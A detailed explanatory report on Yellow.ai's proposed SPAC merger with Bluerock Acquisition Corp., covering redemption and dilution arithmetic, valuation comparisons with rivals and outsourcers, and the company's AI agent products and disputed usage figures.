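# Yellow.ai's plan to list through a SPAC and buy call centres to automate

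## What has Yellow.ai announced, and has the deal closed?

Yellow.ai sells AI agents for customer service. These are programs built on language models that talk with a company's customers by voice or text and act in that company's computer systems, for instance to take a payment. On 3 August 2026, Yellow.ai agreed to merge with Bluerock Acquisition Corp., a shell company listed on Nasdaq. The merger would take Yellow.ai public and bring in new cash. Yellow.ai plans to spend part of that cash buying outsourcers, the firms that run call centres for other companies, and rebuilding them around its own software.

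By early December 2026, the two companies had signed their agreement and filed the main document that US securities law requires, but the merger had not closed and Yellow.ai had not announced the purchase of any outsourcer.

### The two companies

Raghu Ravinutala, Rashid Khan and Jaya Kishore Reddy founded Yellow.ai in 2016. All three still work there, Ravinutala as chief executive. Most of the published figures about the company come from the press release of 3 August, available in Webindia123's *Yellow.ai, a Global Leader in Enterprise Agentic AI, to Go Public* (2026). In it, Yellow.ai reported more than 650 corporate clients, 16 billion conversations a year, and unaudited revenue of a little over $34 million for the last financial year. It had raised more than $100 million from investors including the venture capital firm Lightspeed and Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of the software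 company Salesforce.

Bluerock Acquisition Corp. has no products and no sales revenue. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for the first three months of 2026, describes it as a "blank check company" incorporated in the Cayman Islands in July 2025 solely to merge with another business. The company's chairman and chief executive is Ramin Kamfar, who also founded and runs the investment manager Bluerock. Renaissance Capital (2025), a firm that follows stock market debuts, described his team's background as real estate and capital markets. Bluerock told investors that the shell could look for a partner "in any business or industry", so it was not committed in advance to customer service software.

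### How a SPAC merger works

A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) is also called a "blank check company". Unlike an ordinary company, it sells shares to the public before it has a business. The shares are backed only by the cash they raise, and the SPAC then looks for a business to acquire.

Bluerock completed its share sale on 12 December 2025. It raised $172.5 million by selling 17.25 million units at $10 each, according to Perkins Coie (2025), the law firm that advised it. Each unit consisted of one share and a third of a warrant, and a whole warrant gives its holder the right to buy one more share later for $11.50. Bluerock put the money into a trust account, where it will stay in cash, money market funds or short-term US government debt until Bluerock either completes a merger or runs out of time and repays the public shareholders.

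In the first case, the private business takes over the shell's place on the stock exchange. Yellow.ai's owners would receive shares in the merged company, which would carry Yellow.ai's name and trade on Nasdaq under the ticker "YAI". The merged company would also get the cash left in the trust. That amount is uncertain because public shareholders can redeem each share for about $10 plus some interest from the trust instead of staying in.

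A SPAC appeals to a company like Yellow.ai because it can negotiate its price with one counterparty months ahead, instead of finding out on the day what the market will pay. Opinions differ on how good a sign this choice is. *Yellow.ai is going public to buy the call centres*, The Next Web's report on the announcement, calls the SPAC "a structure that has fallen from favour". Nine months earlier, in November 2025, Biswas wrote in the Reuters article *Blockfusion to list in New York via $450 million SPAC deal* that SPACs had come back that year after a long lull, with prominent investors again behind them. Both accounts can be true if the market collapsed and then partly recovered.

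### What the two sides agreed, and what the money is for

The agreement of 3 August gives the merged company a pro forma equity value of about $550 million, which is the value of all its shares at the deal price if no Bluerock shareholder redeems. In addition to the money in the trust, outside investors have committed $30 million through a PIPE (private investment in public equity), in which they will buy shares directly from the company when the merger closes. Yellow.ai's founders and senior managers will also invest some of their own money then. The companies expect to raise more than $200 million in total, but the amount depends on how many shareholders redeem.

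Yellow.ai wants to use the money to develop its software platform, expand its sales in North America and Europe, and buy outsourcers. The Next Web expects "much of the money" to go to the acquisitions.

An outsourcer, or business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, does work that other companies would rather not do themselves. A bank, for example, might pay one to answer its phones. A customer who calls about a lost card hears the bank's name, but the person who answers works for the outsourcer, often in another country. Outsourcers also handle technical support, bookkeeping and personnel administration. Yellow.ai would buy such firms, keep their client contracts and move as much of the work as it can from their workers to its AI agents.

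None of the three founders made a career of running call centres or buying companies, so Yellow.ai brought in two more partners. Kaushik Bhaskar has managed outsourcing operations. Nand Sharma comes from private equity and has experience of roll-ups, in which an investor buys many small firms in one industry and runs them as a single company. The August release presents the group as having the three skills that "a consolidation strategy requires": software from the founders, outsourcing from Bhaskar and acquisitions from Sharma.

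Their job titles suggest how Yellow.ai intends to organise itself. The company's investor page, *Yellow.ai, Global Leader in Enterprise Agentic AI, to Go Public*, lists Bhaskar as chief executive of "AI Services" and Sharma as president and group chief financial officer, with a different finance chief, Vel Kaniappan, for the "Yellow.ai Platform". That looks like a holding company with a software arm and a services arm, planned before Yellow.ai has acquired any firms for the latter. The company is evidently serious about the purchases, since it has given two of its five partners the job of carrying them out.

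Ravinutala justified the deal by predicting, as quoted by Webindia123, that outsourcers are now "mainly driven by humans" but "will move to agents that plan, act and resolve", and that the platform large companies trust to run those agents will define the industry. Even if he is right, that is primarily a reason to build good agents. The plan depends on whether it is also a reason to own call centres, with their payrolls and contracts.

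In December 2025, before they had a deal, Bluerock's managers told investors they were looking for a company with strong growth prospects, "recurring and predictable revenues", experienced managers and listed competitors to compare it with, Renaissance Capital reported. Yellow.ai's software business fits that description fairly well, since it sells subscriptions and reports that large companies now provide over 70% of its recurring revenue. The planned call centre purchases fit the preference for predictable revenue less well, because nobody yet knows what Yellow.ai will buy or at what price.

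As with all SPACs, the sponsor (the firm that set the SPAC up) profits only if some merger goes through. The banks that sold the shares are in a similar position. Bluerock's underwriters are owed $7.35 million in deferred fees, which they have agreed to give up if Bluerock never completes a deal. An endorsement from the sponsor or the underwriters is therefore weaker evidence about Yellow.ai than the same endorsement from an investor free to walk away.

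### Where the deal stands

| Date | Event | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Bluerock completes its stock market debut | Done |
| 3 August 2026 | Yellow.ai and Bluerock announce their merger agreement, with the approval of both boards | Done |
| 4 December 2026 | The companies announce the public filing of the Form S-4 | Done |
| Second half of 2026 | Closing date that the companies gave in August | Not closed |
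| 12 December 2027 | Bluerock's deadline to complete a merger, unless its shareholders extend it | Ahead |

*Yellow.ai and Bluerock Acquisition Corp. Advance Proposed Business Combination* (2026), a press release dated 4 December, reports the latest step, the filing of a Form S-4. The form registers with the SEC the new shares that the merged company will issue, and it contains the proxy statement that Bluerock's shareholders receive before they vote. It must also include audited accounts for Yellow.ai, whereas the August announcement gave only an unaudited revenue figure. The filing is therefore real progress, and it gives outsiders their first chance to check the company's claims about itself against audited figures. It does not mean that anyone other than the two companies' boards has approved the deal.

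The SEC's staff still have to review the Form S-4 and send questions, and the companies will amend it until the SEC declares it effective. The staff check whether the disclosure is adequate, not whether the merger is a good idea. Bluerock then sends out the proxy statement and holds a shareholder meeting, and around that time the public shareholders decide whether to redeem their shares. Finally, Nasdaq has to accept the merged company for listing. Yellow.ai has chosen the Nasdaq Capital Market, the exchange's tier for smaller companies. This tier has the lightest entry requirements, but it still requires a minimum number of shareholders and a minimum value of shares in public hands, which heavy redemptions could make harder to meet.

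The shareholder vote is unlikely to block the merger. According to Bluerock Acquisition Corp.'s quarterly report, the merger needs a majority of the shares that vote. The public holds 17.25 million shares, and the sponsor holds 5.75 million founder shares, which it received for a nominal price and has promised to vote in favour. If every share votes, the merger needs just over 11.5 million votes, and the founder shares supply half of them. Support from about a third of the public shares would be enough, or fewer if some holders don't vote. Public shareholders can vote for the merger and still redeem their shares, so the number of redemptions is a better measure than the vote of how many want to own Yellow.ai.

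In August both companies gave the second half of 2026 as the closing date, which is no longer realistic. They announced the filing on 4 December. SPAC rules that the SEC adopted in 2024 generally require a company to send shareholders the proxy statement at least 20 days before the meeting. For a vote by 31 December, the SEC would have had to finish its review, and Bluerock to send out the documents, by 11 December, a week after the announcement. SEC staff commonly take about a month to send their first comments. The SEC lets companies submit drafts in confidence, so part of the review may have taken place before December, but even then a closing in 2026 would need everything to go right over the holidays. A closing in early 2027 looks like the optimistic case.

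A delay of a few months would not in itself endanger the merger, because Bluerock has until December 2027, 24 months after its debut, to complete a deal. It can ask its shareholders for an extension, but they would then get another chance to redeem their shares, which would probably shrink the trust before Yellow.ai received any of the money.

Deals of this kind can fail after signing, however, and one did while Yellow.ai was preparing its filing. In November 2025 Blockfusion, a data centre operator, agreed to merge with Blue Acquisition Corp., a SPAC with no connection to Bluerock despite the similar name. Biswas put the deal's value at $450 million, not far below Yellow.ai's. The two sides amended the agreement six times. Blockfusion ended it on 1 December 2026, a day after the deadline for closing passed with conditions still unmet, according to *Blockfusion terminates SPAC merger with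 Blue Acquisition Corp* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the SEC filing. One case doesn't show how often such mergers fail, but it does show that one can fail a year after signing, and Yellow.ai's deal is four months old.

Yellow.ai has not publicly named any outsourcer that it intends to buy. The Next Web reported the strategy and the two hires in August but named no target. VIPdesk, which runs customer service for other companies, appears on Yellow.ai's investor page, where its chief AI officer, Jeff Kramp, praises the software. The page presents VIPdesk as a client, and nothing on it suggests that Yellow.ai wants to buy the company.

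The lack of purchases is little evidence of whether Yellow.ai is serious, because the company has not yet received the money for buying call centres. The cash in the trust stays there until the merger closes, and the PIPE investors pay only at closing. If Yellow.ai has lined up a large acquisition, Bluerock's shareholders should expect to read about it in the Form S-4 or its amendments before they vote.

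## How much cash would the merger bring, and at what price?

The two companies expect the merger to raise more than $200 million, but it will do so only if almost no Bluerock shareholders redeem their shares for cash. Bluerock's share price and the record of other SPACs suggest that most will. If nine in ten do, Yellow.ai would receive less than $50 million before fees, less than half what it has raised from investors since 2016. The agreed price, about nine times Yellow.ai's yearly revenue, is low compared with what investors have paid for the most sought-after private companies in customer service AI, but far above what they pay for listed outsourcers.

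### Where the cash would come from

Most of the money is in Bluerock's trust account. On 31 March 2026 the trust held $174.2 million, or $10.10 for each of the 17.25 million public shares, according to Bluerock Acquisition Corp.'s quarterly report. It had earned $1.47 million of interest in three months, about 8.5 cents a share. At that rate the trust would reach about $178 million, or $10.33 a share, by early December. The examples below use a round $175 million.

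The PIPE adds $30 million if the merger closes. This is the only part of the total that redemptions cannot reduce, because PIPE investors have no right to redeem. The August announcement, as published by Webindia123, gives no figure for what Yellow.ai's founders and managers will invest alongside the institutions.

Founder shares and warrants dilute the other shareholders but bring in little or no cash at closing. Public investors received 5.75 million warrants with their units, and the sponsor and the bank Cantor Fitzgerald bought another 4.5 million for $1 each. If holders exercised all 10.25 million warrants at $11.50, the company would collect about $118 million. They will do so only if the shares trade above $11.50, so Yellow.ai cannot count on that money.

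SPAC mergers conventionally value every share at $10. On that basis, and assuming that the PIPE investors also pay $10, the headline value of the merged company can be rebuilt as follows:

| Holder | Shares | Value at $10 | Cash brought in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow.ai's existing owners | 30 million | $300 million | None (they contribute the company) |
| Bluerock's public shareholders | 17.25 million | $172.5 million | Up to about $175 million |
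| Bluerock's sponsor | 5.75 million | $57.5 million | Almost none |
| PIPE investors | 3 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Total | 56 million | $560 million | Up to about $205 million |

The companies put the value at about $550 million. The $10 million gap may be rounding, since The Next Web puts the pre-money valuation at "roughly" $300 million. It would also disappear if the sponsor had agreed to give up a million founder shares, a concession sponsors often make to get a deal signed. The Form S-4 is the place to check, because the SEC's 2024 rules require a SPAC to show how its dilution changes at several redemption levels.

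The rebuilt total also shows that the $550 million is a poor measure of Yellow.ai's own value. More than a third of that figure is cash that Bluerock's shareholders and the PIPE investors may or may not leave in the company, and another tenth is the sponsor's nearly free stake.

The same arithmetic explains the forecast of "more than $200 million". The trust and the PIPE together come to about $205 million if nobody redeems, so the forecast is the best case. Redemptions of 5% would bring the total below $200 million unless the founders and managers made up the difference.

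### Why shareholders redeem

A public shareholder can sell a Bluerock share on any trading day or redeem it at the merger vote. If the share trades below its part of the trust, redeeming pays more than selling. Redeeming also makes more sense than keeping the share, unless the holder expects the merged company's shares to be worth more than the cash.

After the deal became public, Bluerock's shares traded for less than their part of the trust. Options Analysis Suite's *BLRK*, a page of market data, put the value of all the company's shares at $231.6 million in late August, or about $10.07 for each of the 23 million shares. Each public share's part of the trust was then worth about $10.24, so a holder who waited and redeemed would get at least 17 cents more per share than one who sold.

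A small discount is normal because a buyer has to wait months for the redemption payment, so it doesn't show that investors dislike Yellow.ai. But not many of them can have expected the merged company's shares to trade at, say, $12, or they would have bid Bluerock's price well above the trust value. In June, before the announcement, Bluerock's units had last traded at the same $10.07, according to Renaissance Capital's *Bluerock Acquisition*. A unit includes a third of a warrant as well as a share, so the two prices are not strictly comparable, but the news of the merger evidently caused no rush to buy.

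Redeeming is also attractive because an investor who bought a unit for $10 can split it, redeem the share and keep the fraction of a warrant. The investor gets the $10 back with interest and has a free chance to profit if Yellow.ai does well. Many of the hedge funds that buy into SPACs do so for this low-risk return and never intend to own the business the SPAC finds.

Bluerock's only limit on redemptions is that no shareholder, or group acting together, may redeem more than 15% of the public shares without the company's consent. This stops a single large fund from threatening a mass redemption to get better terms. It doesn't protect the trust, since seven unconnected holders could empty it by each redeeming up to 15%.

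The right to redeem also holds up Bluerock's share price, but only until the redemption deadline, so two reassuring statistics about the company are nearly meaningless. Options Analysis Suite gives its shares a beta of 0.02, meaning that they hardly move when the wider market does. *Bluerock Acquisition Corp. (NASDAQ:BLRK) Shares Shorted* (Wilder, 2026) reports that short sellers, who profit when a share falls, had bet against only 1,135 shares in mid-October, down from 1,918 two weeks earlier. Around 60,000 shares changed hands on an average day. Whatever short sellers think of Yellow.ai, they have little to gain from betting against a share that its holder can soon exchange for more than $10 in cash.

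### What redemptions would leave for Yellow.ai

When a public shareholder redeems a share, both the share and its cash leave the deal. The founder shares remain because the sponsor has waived its right to redeem them in the merger. They have almost no cash behind them, so each redemption reduces the average cash per remaining share on Bluerock's side.

The table shows the effect before fees. The "SPAC-side" shares are those of the remaining public holders, the sponsor and the PIPE investors. The last column gives the value per share of the merged company, counting the shares of Yellow.ai's existing owners and assuming Yellow.ai's business is worth the agreed $300 million.

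| Public shares redeemed | Cash for the merged company | SPAC-side shares | Cash per SPAC-side share | Value per share if Yellow.ai is worth $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $205 million | 26 million | $7.88 | $9.02 |
| 50% | $117.5 million | 17.4 million | $6.76 | $8.81 |
| 90% | $47.5 million | 10.5 million | $4.53 | $8.59 |

At 90% redemptions, for example, $17.5 million stays in the trust and the PIPE adds $30 million. That comes to $4.53 per share across the remaining 1.725 million public shares, the 5.75 million founder shares and the 3 million PIPE shares. Yellow.ai's owners would give up shares with a nominal value of $10 each for less than half that amount in cash.

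Fees reduce the total further. Bluerock's underwriters collect their deferred $7.35 million when the merger closes. If the full fee is due regardless of redemptions, it would take more than 40% of what remained in the trust at the 90% redemption level. Yellow.ai would then have about $40 million before paying its own lawyers, accountants and advisers.

Because of the founder shares, shareholders who don't redeem lose money even if Yellow.ai's business is worth exactly the agreed $300 million. With no redemptions, they exchange a claim on more than $10 in cash for a share worth $9.02. For each share to be worth $10, the business would have to be worth about $355 million, and that figure hardly changes with redemptions. The extra $55 million or so is roughly the value, at $10 a share, of the founder shares, which the sponsor received for almost nothing.

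If Yellow.ai is worth less than the agreed price, the amount of cash matters much more. If the business were worth $150 million, each share would have $6.34 behind it with no redemptions but $4.88 with 90% redeemed, because less cash would be left to offset the loss. A shareholder who expects others to redeem therefore has more reason to do the same, so redemptions can lead to more redemptions.

The warrants dilute the other shareholders if the share price rises above $11.50. The number of warrants stays at 10.25 million however many shares are redeemed. At a share price of $15, each warrant would let its holder buy a share for $3.50 less than it was worth, which would transfer about $36 million from the other shareholders. The loss per share would be bearable with 56 million shares outstanding, but larger with the roughly 40 million that would remain after heavy redemptions.

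The sponsor could profit even if public shareholders lose money. It paid $3 million for private warrants and a nominal price for its founder shares. If it keeps all the founder shares, it can recover the $3 million at a share price of little more than 50 cents. If the price fell from $10 to $5, public shareholders who kept their shares would lose half their value, while the sponsor's stake would be worth nearly $29 million.

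### How other SPAC mergers have gone

Redemptions of around 90% are realistic. In August 2026, shareholders of Bleichroeder Acquisition Corp. II approved a merger with Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers, by 21.5 million votes to 2.6 million. Public holders also redeemed 26 million of their 28.75 million shares, or 90.6%, according to secwatch.observer's *Shareholders approve Pasqal business combination; ~26M shares redeemed* (2026). The same rate at Bluerock would leave about $16 million in the trust.

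The trust can also run down before a merger is signed. *iRocket Agrees $400 Million SPAC Merger With BPGC Despite Depleted Trust* (Particle.news, 2025) reports that the SPAC BPGC Acquisition had only about $1.6 million left in trust in July 2025, when it agreed to a $400 million merger with the rocket maker iRocket. The partners planned to make up the shortfall with a PIPE. Bluerock is in a better position than BPGC was, since it has not yet needed to extend its deadline. Pasqal's SPAC is a closer comparison for Bluerock, because all of that SPAC's public shares were still outstanding at the vote.

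Two deals are too few to establish an average, and not every SPAC loses nearly all its cash to redemptions. Holders' decision to redeem or keep their shares depends largely on whether the share price is above or below the trust value at the time. Boardroom Alpha's *SPAC IPO Update* (2026), a daily bulletin on the SPAC market, listed the biggest price moves on 3 August, the day of Yellow.ai's announcement. Eight of the SPACs on the list had announced a merger. Four traded between $10.85 and $12.06, and the other four at $9.26, $8.69, $6.60 and $5.08.

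The two lowest prices are the most informative. An investor who could still redeem a share for about $10 in cash would not sell it for $5.08, so the redemption deadline had probably passed, and those prices reflected what investors would pay for the merging business alone. A list of the day's biggest movers exaggerates the extremes, but it does show how far a share can fall once holders can no longer redeem it for cash from the trust.

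The best-known study of the subject, *A Sober Look at SPACs* (Klausner, Ohlrogge and Ruan, 2022), covers 47 SPACs that merged between January 2019 and June 2020. They had sold their shares for $10 each, but the median SPAC held only $6.67 of cash per share by the time it merged. Bluerock would hold close to that amount per share if half of its public shares were redeemed. Most of the companies' share prices fell after the merger. Among companies that had been listed for at least a year, the average fall in the first year was about a third. Prices fell most where the SPAC had the least cash per share.

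This last finding matters most for Yellow.ai because it suggests that the shareholders who stayed paid for the dilution, rather than the owners of the companies that merged. The study's sample is small and predates both the 2021 boom and the SEC's stricter disclosure rules of 2024, so its averages may not hold for a deal that closes in 2027. But the dilution it describes follows from arithmetic, and Bluerock has the usual sources of it: founder shares equal to a quarter of all its shares before the merger, and warrants that survive redemption.

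Some companies have rewarded shareholders who kept their shares through a long wait. SoundHound, which sells voice AI that answers customers' calls and takes restaurant orders, listed through a SPAC in April 2022. Its shares had fallen to around $1 by the end of that year, but two years later they traded near $20.

### Why a company would still choose a SPAC

The main advantage for Yellow.ai is that it negotiated its price in August, so its owners already know roughly how many shares they will get. In a conventional stock market debut, a bad week in the market can force a company to cut its price or call off the sale after months of work.

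Speed is a weaker reason to choose a SPAC than it used to be. A SPAC has already gone through its own listing, which can save the private company time. But the SEC's 2024 rules brought the disclosure required for SPAC mergers closer to that for an ordinary IPO, and Yellow.ai took four months after signing the agreement to make its first public filing of the Form S-4.

A company of Yellow.ai's size may also have few other ways to list. Large funds and banks tend to pass over businesses with yearly revenue of $34 million, but SPAC sponsors have strong reasons to consider them. Sponsors also have money available. Boardroom Alpha counted five new SPACs between 24 and 31 July 2026, which raised $935 million in total, excluding any extra units sold to meet demand. Once listed, Yellow.ai could buy outsourcers partly with shares, which would help if the merger leaves it with little cash.

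The drawback is that the agreement fixes the price but not the amount of cash. Other companies have protected themselves with a minimum cash condition, which lets them abandon the merger if redemptions leave too little money. Ursa Major, a rocket engine maker that agreed to a $1.6 billion SPAC merger in August 2026, negotiated a minimum of $150 million from the trust and PIPE together, according to secwatch.observer's *Bleichroeder Acquisition Corp III to merge with Ursa Major Technologies* (2026). Yellow.ai's deal would fall short of that minimum if investors redeemed more than about 31% of the public shares.

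Any minimum-cash condition would appear in the merger agreement, which accompanies the Form S-4. A high minimum would protect the acquisition plan but make the merger more likely to collapse. Without a minimum, Yellow.ai could end up with the costs of a public company and too little cash to carry out the plan that the listing was meant to fund. The two sides could still raise more through the PIPE before closing, or persuade some shareholders not to redeem by offering them part of the sponsor's founder shares.

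A SPAC would be an expensive way for Yellow.ai to raise money if most of the SPAC's shareholders redeemed their shares. At 90% redemptions, the sponsor's founder shares would be worth $57.5 million at the deal price, more than all the cash the merger brought in. Underwriters of a conventional IPO of this size typically charge about 7% of the money raised.

### Is nine times revenue a fair price?

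The pre-money valuation of $300 million is about 8.8 times Yellow.ai's unaudited revenue of a little over $34 million, which is the "nine times" that The Next Web cites from the news site Unite.ai. The multiple is higher for a shareholder who stays in at $10 a share, because that share is worth $10 only if Yellow.ai's business is worth about $355 million, or more than ten times revenue.

Private investors have paid far more for the leading companies. Sierra, a San Francisco company that also sells AI agents for customer service, raised money at a valuation of $10 billion in September 2025 and announced two months later that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million. That values it at close to a hundred times revenue. But Sierra reached that revenue in less than two years of selling its product, whereas Yellow.ai has taken ten years to reach a third of it. Investors were paying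 for Sierra's growth, so its multiple is not a fair guide to the value of a company without similar growth.

The sale of Cognigy is a better guide, because a buyer from the industry paid for the whole company. Cognigy, a German maker of AI agents for call centres, was founded in 2016, the same year as Yellow.ai. In July 2025 NICE, a large listed supplier of call centre software, agreed to buy it for about $955 million. NICE expected Cognigy to have about $85 million of annual recurring revenue in 2026, about 80% more than in 2025. The price was about 11 times the 2026 figure and about 20 times the 2025 figure. Yellow.ai's price is less than half as high a multiple of its current revenue, which would be a bargain if it were growing nearly as fast as Cognigy and a reasonable discount if it were growing slowly.

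But the stock market can value a company that sells software for automating conversations at a small fraction of its revenue when clients leave. LivePerson, a listed American company in this business, had revenue of $312 million in 2024, and at the end of 2025 its shares were together worth less than a third of that. It had shrinking sales and heavy debts, so it marks the bottom of the range.

Outsourcers sell for much less, relative to revenue, than growing software companies. At the end of 2025, Teleperformance and Concentrix, two of the largest call centre operators, each had a market value of less than half its yearly revenue, not counting debt. Buyers of whole companies have paid more. In July 2025 Capgemini, a French consulting group, agreed to pay $3.3 billion for the outsourcer WNS, about 2.6 times its yearly revenue. WNS specialised in data and financial work, which earns better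 margins than answering phones.

A price of nine times revenue makes sense only for Yellow.ai's current software business. Each outsourcer it buys would add revenue that investors value at a much lower multiple, at least until Yellow.ai had automated the work and raised profits. Shareholders should not multiply the merged company's future revenue by nine, or treat growth from acquisitions as evidence that the price is justified.

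AI shares also fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, after the two sides had agreed on that price. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5% on 5 November, and on 4 December, the day the companies announced their filing, it stood slightly lower, at 24,187, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). The $300 million does not adjust automatically when comparable companies become cheaper. Bluerock's shareholders can press for a lower price only indirectly, by redeeming their shares, and the fall gives them another reason to do so. The two boards could respond by amending the agreement to give Yellow.ai's owners fewer shares.

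## What does Yellow.ai sell, and what does its record show?

The price agreed in August depends on Yellow.ai's software. Large companies use the software, and industry analysts rate it as good, though not among the best. But Yellow.ai earns very little for the amount of work it reports, and its workforce shrank by more than half between 2022 and the end of 2025. Almost all the evidence of how well the software performs comes from the company.

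### From scripted chatbots to AI agents

Yellow.ai started as Yellow Messenger. It sold a platform on which other companies could build chatbots for their customers, suppliers or workers. The bots ran on about 25 channels, including WhatsApp and the telephone, according to *Yellow Messenger*, a short World Economic Forum profile of the company.

Chatbots of that generation followed a script. Their builders listed everything a customer might want (the industry calls these "intents"), collected sample phrases for each, and drew up a decision tree of questions and answers. A customer who typed "where's my parcel" was sent to the delivery branch. A customer whose request the builders had not foreseen got an apology or was passed to a worker. *Nexus*, a Yellow.ai blog post, describes that era as one of "manually curating intent lists, and laboring over brittle integrations".

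Inc42's *Quick Commerce In 2026, Layoffs At Yellow.ai & More* (2025), a newsletter from an Indian start-up news site, dates Yellow.ai's turn to generative AI to 2021. That seems early, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A clearer milestone came in 2023, when Yellow.ai developed YellowG, a language model for customer conversations, according to Outlook Business' *Yellow.ai Lays Off over 100 Staff*. By 2025 the company called itself "agentic", meaning that its software should carry out tasks in a client's systems as well as talk about them.

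### Nexus, Nexus Vox and Nexus EDGE

Nexus is the platform on which clients build, test and run their AI agents. Yellow.ai divides the platform's work into four roles. The "Strategist" looks for tasks worth automating, and the "Architect" turns a plain-language description into a working agent. The "QA Engineer" then simulates thousands of customers, including hostile ones who try to trick the agent into ignoring its instructions. If the agent's performance drops once it is in use, the "Mechanic" looks for the cause, such as an expired login between two systems.

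Yellow.ai promises on its product page, *Introducing NEXUS*, that a client can describe what it wants and have it "done in minutes". Real projects seem to take longer. VIPdesk, an outsourcer that praises the software on Yellow.ai's investor page, took six weeks to launch its chat agent and considered that fast, though the launch may predate Nexus. Setup time matters for the acquisition plan because an outsourcer may serve dozens of clients, each with its own procedures and computer systems. Yellow.ai also offers a connector for older systems, so a call centre doesn't have to replace them first.

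Nexus Vox, the voice product, is the most relevant one for call centres. According to its product page, *Nexus Vox*, it can copy a person's voice from a ten-second recording and understands more than 500 languages and dialects. The August merger announcement lists 135 languages, perhaps because it doesn't count dialects. Yellow.ai also says Vox starts to reply within 0.4 seconds of the customer speaking, according to Speech Technology's *Yellow.ai Launches Nexus Vox*.

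Speed is the main selling point. Many voice agents use separate programs from different suppliers to turn speech into text, write an answer with a language model and read it out. Each handover between programs adds delay and can fail. Ravinutala calls such systems "a Frankenstein's monster" and says that in Vox the voice and the language model run together. It is unclear how that fits with Yellow.ai's use of outside models, since sending a request to OpenAI, for instance, would add a handover. The company may keep most calls on models it runs itself.

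On 29 September 2026, Yellow.ai launched Nexus EDGE, a desktop program for a client's own workers. It deals with IT, personnel and operations problems on the worker's computer, according to the launch announcement, *Yellow.ai Launches Nexus EDGE, the Agentic Desktop Interface* (2026). It can do only what the worker already has permission to do. That limits the damage it can cause, but also its usefulness, because many people call an IT help desk when they lack permission to fix something. Outsourcers do this kind of work too, so EDGE could widen what Yellow.ai might automate after buying an outsourcer.

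### Using several companies' models

Yellow.ai says on its investor page, *Yellow.ai Powers AI Agents That Think, Act, and Resolve*, that Nexus divides work among more than 15 language models, some from OpenAI and Anthropic and some of its own. It gives speed and accuracy as the reasons, but dividing the work can also control costs. Almost any model can answer a question about opening hours, but deciding whether a partial refund fits the client's policy takes a better one, which may cost many times as much to run. If most requests are routine, sending them to cheap models saves a lot of money, provided the software identifies the difficult ones.

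Routing also makes Yellow.ai less dependent on any one supplier. If OpenAI raised its prices or suffered an outage, Yellow.ai could move the work to another model. It would have to retest its agents, because instructions that work well with one model can fail with another. It would still depend on the leading AI companies as a group, and those companies sell tools that clients can use to build their own agents.

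In the August announcement, Yellow.ai argues that language models are becoming interchangeable and that the lasting profits will go to the software built on them. Cheap, interchangeable models would lower its rivals' costs as well as its own, so Yellow.ai needs an advantage that rivals cannot copy. It points to its data, saying that every conversation improves the platform. The size of that advantage depends on how much the company is allowed to use what it learns from one client's conversations for another client, which banks, hospitals and similar clients often restrict.

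### Revenue, losses and growth

The headline figures in the August announcement include unaudited revenue of just over $34 million, but not profit or loss, cash in hand or the share of revenue from the largest clients. Investors can look for all three in the Form S-4. Accounting rules require listed companies to disclose when a single client provides 10% or more of revenue.

Yellow.ai has raised $103 million from investors in ten years. A company has to fund its cash losses with money from investors or lenders, so unless Yellow.ai also borrowed heavily, its cash losses over that time total about $100 million at most. A $78 million round in August 2021 had already brought the amount raised to about $102 million, so the company has gone five years with almost no new money from investors. Either its losses since then have been moderate, or it is running short of cash, or both.

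The evidence on growth is second-hand. *Yellow.ai Layoffs*, a page on the job-cuts tracker Layoffcheck, cites Inc42 as reporting that revenue at Yellow.ai's Indian company fell slightly in the 2025 financial year, while management claimed the whole group grew by roughly 40%. Both figures could be right if, for example, new American clients sign with a different company in the group. Even 40% would be only half the growth rate NICE expected of Cognigy when it bought that company.

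### What counts as a conversation?

Yellow.ai's annual revenue of $34 million works out at about 0.2 cents for each of the 16 billion conversations it reports a year. That is too little to pay for a conversation in the ordinary sense. In the United States, a business pays around a cent a minute to connect a phone call, excluding the cost of any AI. Intercom, a rival, has charged 99 cents for each customer request that its AI agent resolves. At that price, Yellow.ai's revenue would pay for about 34 million resolved requests, or one for every 470 conversations it reports.

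The number is also implausibly high per client. Sixteen billion conversations a year among 650 clients is an average of nearly 25 million each, or about 67,000 a day. A large bank or phone company may have that many customer conversations, but it is hard to believe that 650 companies average that many.

Yellow.ai is probably counting something much smaller than a call, perhaps single messages or automatic notices, such as delivery updates sent to millions of people on WhatsApp. Its figures for Waste Connections, a North American refuse collection company, also suggest this. On its investor page, Yellow.ai reports a volume of more than 15 million for this client and more than 100,000 unique customers. That is around 150 contacts per customer, which seems high for refuse collection unless Yellow.ai counts each message or each step of a call separately.

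The 16 billion may be an accurate count of such events, but it doesn't measure how much call centre work the software does. If 1% of them were full conversations, Yellow.ai would earn about 21 cents per conversation, a believable price for automated chat.

Revenue per client is more informative. It averages about $52,000 a year, not much more than the median pay of one American customer service worker (about $43,000). Yellow.ai describes all 650 clients as "enterprise clients" but also says that enterprise accounts provide just over 70% of its recurring revenue. If the rest comes from smaller businesses outside the 650, the enterprise clients pay an average of about $37,000 a year.

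Most clients probably use Yellow.ai's software for a few limited tasks. Software that did most of a large call centre's work should bring in far more than this average, even though many of the clients are in Asia, where both software and labour cost less. But the average doesn't show how large the biggest contracts are.

### How many clients does Yellow.ai have?

Yellow.ai's client count varies by date and document. Company slides from when it was called Yellow Messenger give more than 500, and the announcement *Yellow.ai Launches Nexus Vox, the First Enterprise Voice AI* gives more than 600.

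| Where the figure appears | Clients | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow Messenger slides, undated | 500+ | 1 billion+ a quarter |
| Inc42, December 2025 | 1,100 | 16 billion+ a year |
| Announcement of Nexus Vox | 600+ | Not given |
| Merger announcement, August 2026 | 650+ | 16 billion a year |
| Yellow.ai's website | 1,300+ "brands" | Not given |

Yellow.ai may have lost hundreds of clients, but the figures could also have harmless explanations. One corporate client can own several brands, so 1,300 brands and 650 clients could both be correct. The 1,100 figure may have included small accounts, or every company that had ever signed up. Yellow.ai says it has deliberately moved towards large, long-term contracts, so it may have let small clients go or stopped counting them. The 1,100 figure could also have been out of date by the layoffs, since the company seems to have used it since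 early 2024.

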